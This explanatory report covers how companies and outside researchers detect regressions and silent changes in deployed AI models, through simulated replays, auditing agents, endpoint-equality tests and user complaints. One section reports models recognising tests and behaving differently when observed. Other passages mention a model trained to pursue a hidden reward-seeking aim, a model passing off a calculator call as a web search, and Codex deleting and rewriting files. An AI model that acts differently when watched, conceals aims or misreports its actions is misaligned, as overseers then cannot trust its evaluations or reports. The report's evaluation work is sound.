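| Extremism, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0% to 0% | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 2.0 |
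| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% to 2.1% | 37.9 to 27.6 | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 56.2 to 37.8 | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7.7% to 0% | 19.7 to 12.0 | 13.2 to 11.4 |

In the last row, the older test's score improved from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real use fell by only about a seventh. A team with only that score might have thought it had removed the fault. Both methods wrongly predicted that sexual content would become rarer, when in fact it rose by two thirds.

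In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse on difficult self-harm tests but no worse with real users. Such a disagreement is not unusual, since Challenging Prompts failed to predict the direction of the real change in 11 of the 27 comparisons. This makes OpenAI's decision easier to defend, though a mistake about self-harm is far more serious than a mistake about tone.

### Forecasts of how often a fault will occur

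The simulation also predicts the rate of each fault, which Challenging Prompts can't do directly. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

A fairer test compares the simulation with the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast on 11 of the 20 faults, and its average score was no better. It did have an advantage on faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer on 8 of 11. A company mainly needs the forecast for such large changes.

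The team registered its first predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The paper's main comparisons use the second set. The first set, the only one made before the release, did not beat either the older tests or the no-change forecast by more than chance could explain.

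Williams and colleagues report all this themselves, along with two mistakes they found after seeing the results. Correcting each mistake made their method look worse. Most companies publish less than this about their tests, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main comparison because the conversations are private.

### Faults the simulation misjudges or can't reach

The worst forecast concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this to the user as a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later found the behaviour by running their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. But the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

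To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation's software. Software differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main mismatch.

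The forecast error for emotional reliance is more worrying for anyone interested in sycophancy. The simulation forecast 10.6 such replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, slightly below the previous model's real rate of 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. The software mismatch may explain this error as well, but the method is poorly suited to measuring emotional reliance anyway, because the new model writes only the last reply in a conversation that the old model has shaped. A warmer model might have led the user into a different conversation ten messages earlier. Early attempts to simulate several turns did not improve the forecasts much.

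OpenAI says the method can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would still appear 5,000 times a day on a service that handles a billion messages daily. Old conversations also can't contain requests for a feature that doesn't exist yet.

The sample leaves out a good deal of real use because it excludes business customers, developers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. In the remaining conversations, the rate of a fault often varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may be one reason. A forecast about a new model can therefore go out of date when someone edits its system prompt.

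The comparison with real use can also miss faults, because the same grader counts them before and after the release. If the grader can't detect a subtle kind of flattery, both counts will omit it and the forecast will still look accurate.

The method could probably have measured the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because the flattery was common and visible in a single reply. But someone would have had to write instructions for a grader to count flattery, or flattery would have had to count as misbehaviour in the audit. OpenAI had no sycophancy test at the time, so it is doubtful that anyone there would have written those instructions.

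Outside researchers can run a weaker version of the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI warns that people now use AI differently, so these older conversations may not provoke the same faults. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat test correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

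### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they look like ordinary use, while most tests don't. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to say which came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

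GPT-5.2 also thought unprompted about how someone might check or judge its behaviour. Its reasoning mentioned this in 62% and 76% of cases in two groups of conventional alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. OpenAI reports that in o3 and later models this habit grew during training meant to improve their capabilities. The habit is not the result of training on the alignment tests.

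Models have sometimes behaved differently when they recognised that they were being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, reports that this was METR's main concern in its review of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

The six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in tests than in real use, and the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. For example, a test might give a model a long coding task to see whether it obeys a warning not to touch one folder. A model that thinks the test measures persistence may touch the folder to finish the task, and so score lower for caution than it would in real use.

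Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can push scores up or down, so a company can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. Simulated conversations avoid most of the problem for now, but the evidence for this comes from one model, and a later model may be better at telling them from real ones.

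### Simulating tools and customers

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model can act than when it only has to write. If an engineer once asked GPT-5.4 to tidy a database, OpenAI can't let an unreleased model repeat the job on the live database, because the model might delete it. OpenAI also can't easily restore the database to the state it was in when the engineer made the request.

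OpenAI has another language model simulate what each tool would have returned. At first, when a judge saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, records of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some live services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

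They used this method to rerun, with GPT-5.5, about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted that the new model would be more misaligned in most of the categories they tracked. OpenAI still released GPT-5.5, so managers evidently weigh an unfavourable forecast without treating it as an automatic bar to release.

Companies that build products on these models can simulate their customers too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests changes to its customer service agents. It can run a batch of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. These runs have caught regressions in behaviour, failed tool calls and a faulty server setup before they reached customers. Nubank uses stand-ins for tools that make changes, so the tests can't show delays, lasting changes to an account or faults in the bank's own systems.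 The bank still relies on live tests with customers to decide what to release.

### AI agents that look for unlisted faults

Replays show what a model does in situations that have already come up. To test a model in new situations, companies use AI agents that question it as a curious or hostile person might. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025. It uses three models. An *auditor* invents a situation and talks to the *target*, the model under test. A *judge* then reads the transcript and scores it.

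A person might ask the auditor to test whether the target flatters people about their finances. The auditor could play a man who wants to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, supply invented accounts and press the target when it objects. The auditor can try hundreds of variations overnight.

The weak point of these audits is realism, because the auditor has to invent everything. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) notes that the result can look contrived or contradict itself, which helps the target recognise a test. Developers have responded with a more realistic second version, Petri 2.0, and with audits that start from real work. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic began some audits with selected sessions in which its own staff had used Claude Code. The continuation audits in the 2026 paper start from harmless public coding sessions. The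 target takes over a real, half-finished task, and the auditor only has to continue it.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that results can also depend on what the auditor knows at the start. A company that compares two versions of a model should give the auditor the same briefing both times. Otherwise it may conclude that the model got worse when the auditor was just better informed. Some researchers have adapted Petri to measure how often a fault occurs, but the rate is hard to interpret when the auditor is looking for faults. A model that flatters in 30% of such conversations may do so far less often with ordinary users.

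There is little evidence on whether these agents find the same problems that people do. The closest comparison comes from experiments that Anthropic described in 2025. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim, which was to get high reward even where users would not want the resulting behaviour, and asked four teams to discover what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Anthropic later gave an AI agent a version of the same task. A single attempt usually failed, and pooling many attempts succeeded less than half the time.

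That fault was deliberately hidden, so the result may have little bearing on a change of tone that anyone can notice. A more useful experiment would be to plant several ordinary faults, such as mild flattery or a tendency to forget earlier instructions, in copies of one model, and have staff and auditing agents examine the same copies for the same number of hours.

A company can use an agent to follow up a person's hunch. In the shorter-replies example, it could ask the agent to investigate the two testers' remark about overconfidence by holding 500 conversations with each version, on questions whose answers the team already knows. By the next morning, the testers would have either examples to show their colleagues or a reason to doubt their impression.

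## Detecting changes in a model from outside the company

A company can rerun its tests on any version of a model it has kept. People outside the company usually have only the current model and any replies they saved. They can often show that a model has changed, but showing that it has got worse is much harder. This difficulty affected a well-known 2023 study.

### The prime-number test of 2023

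By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4 had declined. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI still offered to developers. One task had 500 questions asking whether a number is prime. Between March and June, GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply also shrank from 821 characters to about 4. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version mostly just answered "No".

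All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. A set like that can't distinguish skill from habit, as three imaginary models show:

| Model | Score on 500 primes | Score on 500 non-primes | Score on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "not prime" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Does the arithmetic, with some slips | 90% | 90% | 90% |

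If a company replaced the first model with the second, the score on primes would fall from 100% to 0%, though neither model can do the task.

For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the same models 500 non-primes, which the original test had lacked. The numbers were similar in size to the original primes, and none had small factors that a model could easily spot. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number non-prime. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. None of the four versions could tell primes from non-primes. Even when the March GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it listed the possible divisors and said none of them worked, without doing the division.

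The study's programming result had a similar weakness. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10% in the June version, which had started putting formatting marks around its code. The automatic judge couldn't run answers with those marks, and nobody had checked whether the code between them was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). They say capabilities come from the long initial training, which a company doesn't repeat, while later training changes behaviour often and cheaply. (The distinction is less clear now that labs also use later training to teach models to reason.) They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed a lot, but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability.

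That is right, but the formatting marks broke software that passed GPT-4's code straight to another program, whether or not the model could still write good code. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and point out that users put a lot of work into finding prompts that suit their task, and that a change in behaviour can undo this work.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

Another approach is to ignore quality and ask only whether two services give the same replies equally often. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test of this kind for open-weight models, which many hosting companies run for paying customers. A host may compress the weights to save money, or make a mistake in the settings, and the customer would see only slightly different text. The test works like this:

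1. Choose some prompts. The main version used 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. Collect about ten replies to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and ten from the service under test.
3. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, counting the positions at which they have the same token or character.
4. Calculate the distance D = (average match within the trusted replies) + (average match within the service's replies) − 2 × (average match between the two groups).
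5. Shuffle all the replies, deal them into two random groups and calculate D again. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random deals give a D as large as the real one, conclude that the services differ.

Suppose, for example, that the prompt is "Name a colour". The trusted copy returns blue 80% of the time and green 20%, while the service returns each answer half the time. Two trusted replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two service replies match with probability 0.5, and a trusted reply matches a service reply with the same probability. D is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the service also returned blue 80% of the time and green 20%, D would be zero, apart from random variation in the samples.

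In simulations with known distortions, such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks, the test had a median detection rate of 77%. It could also detect light extra training, even when that training used code and the test used Wikipedia passages. Extra training on one subject evidently changes a model's replies on others, which helps a tester who doesn't know what a company has changed.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 *endpoints* (each is one model as offered by one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. On one measure, Perplexity's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the sample replies from Perplexity's version were unusually alike, so a changed setting may explain the gap just as well as a changed model. Liang,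 who was on the team, co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The team showed no provider the results before publication, however.

Differences in accuracy on programming problems rose only moderately with D, so a large D doesn't necessarily mean worse replies. Testers also can't download a trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude, so they can only compare the service with its own past behavior.

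### Cheaper tests, 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly tried to make such tests cheap enough to run all the time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token back, along with the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages. It could detect a single step of extra training in small open models. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

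The team watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four were in open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The team found none in 19 OpenAI endpoints, which is decent evidence that OpenAI keeps its promise not to alter dated versions. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and two other providers didn't reply. At least one of the 37 changes was probably cosmetic, because only the text of the tokens changed and the probabilities stayed the same.

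Most services don't reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. They therefore devised a test that needs only the text of the reply. They set the randomness as low as possible, so that a model nearly always gives the same first token, and search for odd prompts on which two tokens are tied for most likely. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, which changes how often each token appears in the replies.

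Three replies to each of five such prompts are enough for a check. If a tie still holds, the three replies to a prompt match by chance a quarter of the time. All five prompts would do this only about once in a thousand checks, so when they all do, the model has almost certainly changed. Over 23 days, the researchers saw lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January, the company began sending requests for an old Mistral model to a different, larger one.

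Resellers, who pass customers' requests on to other companies' models, have a motive to substitute a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a reseller's model makes simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, because models differ in which answers they pick most often. The test took 250 requests, cost less than five cents and usually detected a substitution among 16 recent models. But altered settings can trigger a false alarm, and a dishonest reseller that recognised the test could send those requests to the real model.

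*DiFR* (2025) describes a more demanding test by Zhu and colleagues, which requires the tester to run their own copy of the model. For each prompt, the test checks where the service's reply would rank among about 100 replies from that copy. If the service is running the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts.

None of these methods would have helped much with the faults described earlier. They send prompts through the API, so they would have missed all the faults in Claude Code's harness in 2026. Anthropic's misrouting in August 2025 would have been hard to detect in its early stage, because only about two of 250 test requests would have gone to the wrong server.

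### What providers disclose about versions

A tester who finds a change also needs to know which version was running. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine AI companies on the information they publish. All nine offer versioned names through their APIs, but only two publish a list showing which fixed version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot says which dated version the chatbot uses.

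No company gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one evaluated in the published safety tests. Anthropic came closest, by naming a fixed version in its reports. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so better records are technically possible, at least for hosts.

Contracts can also hinder outside testing, since six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so another team might score some companies differently. However, the complete absence of a link between tests and served models probably doesn't depend on who did the scoring.

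### Daily trackers of coding agents

Some outsiders test the whole product instead of the API. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown logged how many tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, each agent completed without help. A tracker like this runs in the same harness as customers use, so it could in principle detect a lower effort setting.

Small samples make it hard for outside trackers to detect changes. Suppose a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the agent passes 60% of them. The 95% margin of error for one day is about 14 percentage points, and two days have to differ by about 19 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026 lowered the score on one evaluation by 3% and lasted four days. Four days of this tracker's results have a margin of about 7 points, so it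 would have missed the fault. Comparing one month with the next, at 1,500 tasks each, could reveal a difference of about 3.5 points, which is useful for detecting a slow decline but takes far too long for most faults.

Brown shows a 90% interval for each day, which is better than showing only a percentage. But over 95 days, about nine or ten intervals will miss the true rate even if nothing changes. He plots the results like share prices, with the previous day's rate as the opening price and that day's rate as the close, which makes it easy to see a trend in what may be noise.

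OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, for instance because the tests require details missing from the instructions. This matters less when a tracker compares an agent with its own past results, since the broken tasks stay the same. But they still waste part of a small sample, and a harmless change in coding style could alter the results on them.

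Larger samples cost money. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A tracker that starts a fresh session for each task also misses faults that appear only in old sessions, such as Claude Code's reasoning bug.

### OpenAI's Codex investigation

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. OpenAI saw no problem in its own use of Codex or in its main product figures, but it investigated anyway and published its findings on 31 October in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025).

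OpenAI moved all employees to the same setup as customers, months before Anthropic promised something similar. It removed more than 60 switches for experimental features to reduce the number of possible causes. It also improved Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. Engineers were soon reviewing more than 100 reports a day, while a small team spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one at a time.

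OpenAI found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but it did find several smaller problems:

- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. OpenAI stopped using it.
- When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Quality fell with each compaction, and a growing share of sessions had at least one.
- When Codex couldn't edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which was risky if something interrupted it halfway.
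- A bug in the way Codex chose tokens made it switch languages in the middle of a sentence, in one case from English to Korean. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

OpenAI also tested web search and two months of changes to the prompt, and found no regression from either. Some users said Codex had become slow, but response times had improved overall. In a few of the conversations they sent in, the model repeated tasks with longer and longer time limits, so those users did wait longer.

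The compaction result shows that a complaint can be accurate even when the model has not got worse. A programmer who starts using Codex for longer jobs will get more summaries and poorer work from the same version. OpenAI also saw customers connecting more outside tools to Codex, and it recommends simple setups for the best performance.

This account comes from the company itself, gives few figures and was incomplete. On 8 January 2026 the developer John Zachary Fitch reported another regression, which he describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. A security measure in version 0.43.0, released on 1 October, changed the settings that Codex passed to the programs it started. On some computers, those programs then switched to a slower way of working without showing an error message. OpenAI had a fix on 9 January.

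In its investigation, OpenAI evaluated every version from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty one. But Fitch says that the fault appeared only in public release builds on computers with certain settings, and OpenAI's test machines may not have had those settings. The bug arrived two weeks after the complaints began, so it can't explain the first ones. Still, it shows that failing to find a large cause doesn't prove the users were wrong.

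### Why complaints are a poor alarm by themselves

Chance alone regularly leaves some users angry. If an agent fails one task in ten and a million people each give it five tasks, about ten of them will see it fail all five. Those ten are much more likely to post about it than people whose tasks all succeeded, and readers who have just had bad results themselves will agree with them.

Users' expectations also rise. In July 2023, Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse and thought it more likely that people were noticing its flaws as the novelty wore off. He thought the lack of release notes was a bigger problem, because nobody could build dependable software on a model that changed without explanation. But three years later, he pointed out that complaints about Claude Code had a real cause.

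Tastes differ too, so nearly every release disappoints somebody, as both the flattering GPT-4o and its cooler successor did.

A complaint thread can mix problems that have different causes. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, one person says Codex keeps hanging, perhaps because of an outage, another says it gets stuck even on a simple task, and a third has found it almost unusable since its full release. Several others just agree. The first person may have a network problem and the third a worse model, but an engineer counting posts would treat both as the same complaint.

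Of the large waves of complaints covered here, those about GPT-4o in April 2025 and about Claude in 2025 and 2026 had substantial causes, and those about Codex had several small ones. In 2023, GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but the evidence that it had lost ability did not hold up. Overall, the complaints were right more often than the word "placebo", common in these arguments, would suggest. These cases can't give a general rate, though, because they are famous ones. A company has little reason to publish a report on complaints that led nowhere, which is partly why OpenAI's Codex report is valuable.

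A sudden rise in complaints is more informative than their number, since a popular product always has some. A strange symptom that several people describe independently is also more informative. Korean in the middle of an English sentence, for example, needs an explanation, while "it got lazy" could describe any model that gives a few poor answers.

### What makes a report useful

Fitch's report gave engineers the cause of a fault, a way to reproduce it and measurements of its effect. Few users can find the cause, but most can provide at least one of the other two. For example, if a programmer writes that an agent "has become careless", the company has nothing to look up. She could instead write that since she installed version 2.14 on Tuesday, the agent has been missing the last file when she asks it to rename something in six files. She could add that this happened in seven of ten fresh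 sessions, and in none of ten after she went back to version 2.13.

Engineers can use the version number and date to work out which changes to examine, and they can try the exact request themselves. The repeated trials help rule out chance, since if the versions were equally good, all seven failures would fall on the new one only about once in 650 times. Her operating system, settings and connected tools also belong in the report, because a fault may appear only with some of them. If the fault appears only after a long break or late in a long session, that may be the most important detail.

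People who use a chatbot usually can't go back to an older version or find out exactly which one they have. They can note the time, the model's name in the menu and their subscription plan. They can also save a dozen prompts from their own work, with several replies to each, and run them again when they suspect a change. It helps if someone else hides the dates before the user judges which replies are better. The prompts also shouldn't all have the same correct answer. Someone who uses a model to check contracts for a missing clause should include some contracts where nothing is missing, or a model that has only started to answer "yes" more often will seem to have improved.

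Reporting a bad conversation through the product's feedback button is often more useful than posting a screenshot, because engineers may then be allowed to read the whole conversation. For Codex, the report also lets them trace the reply to the machine that produced it.
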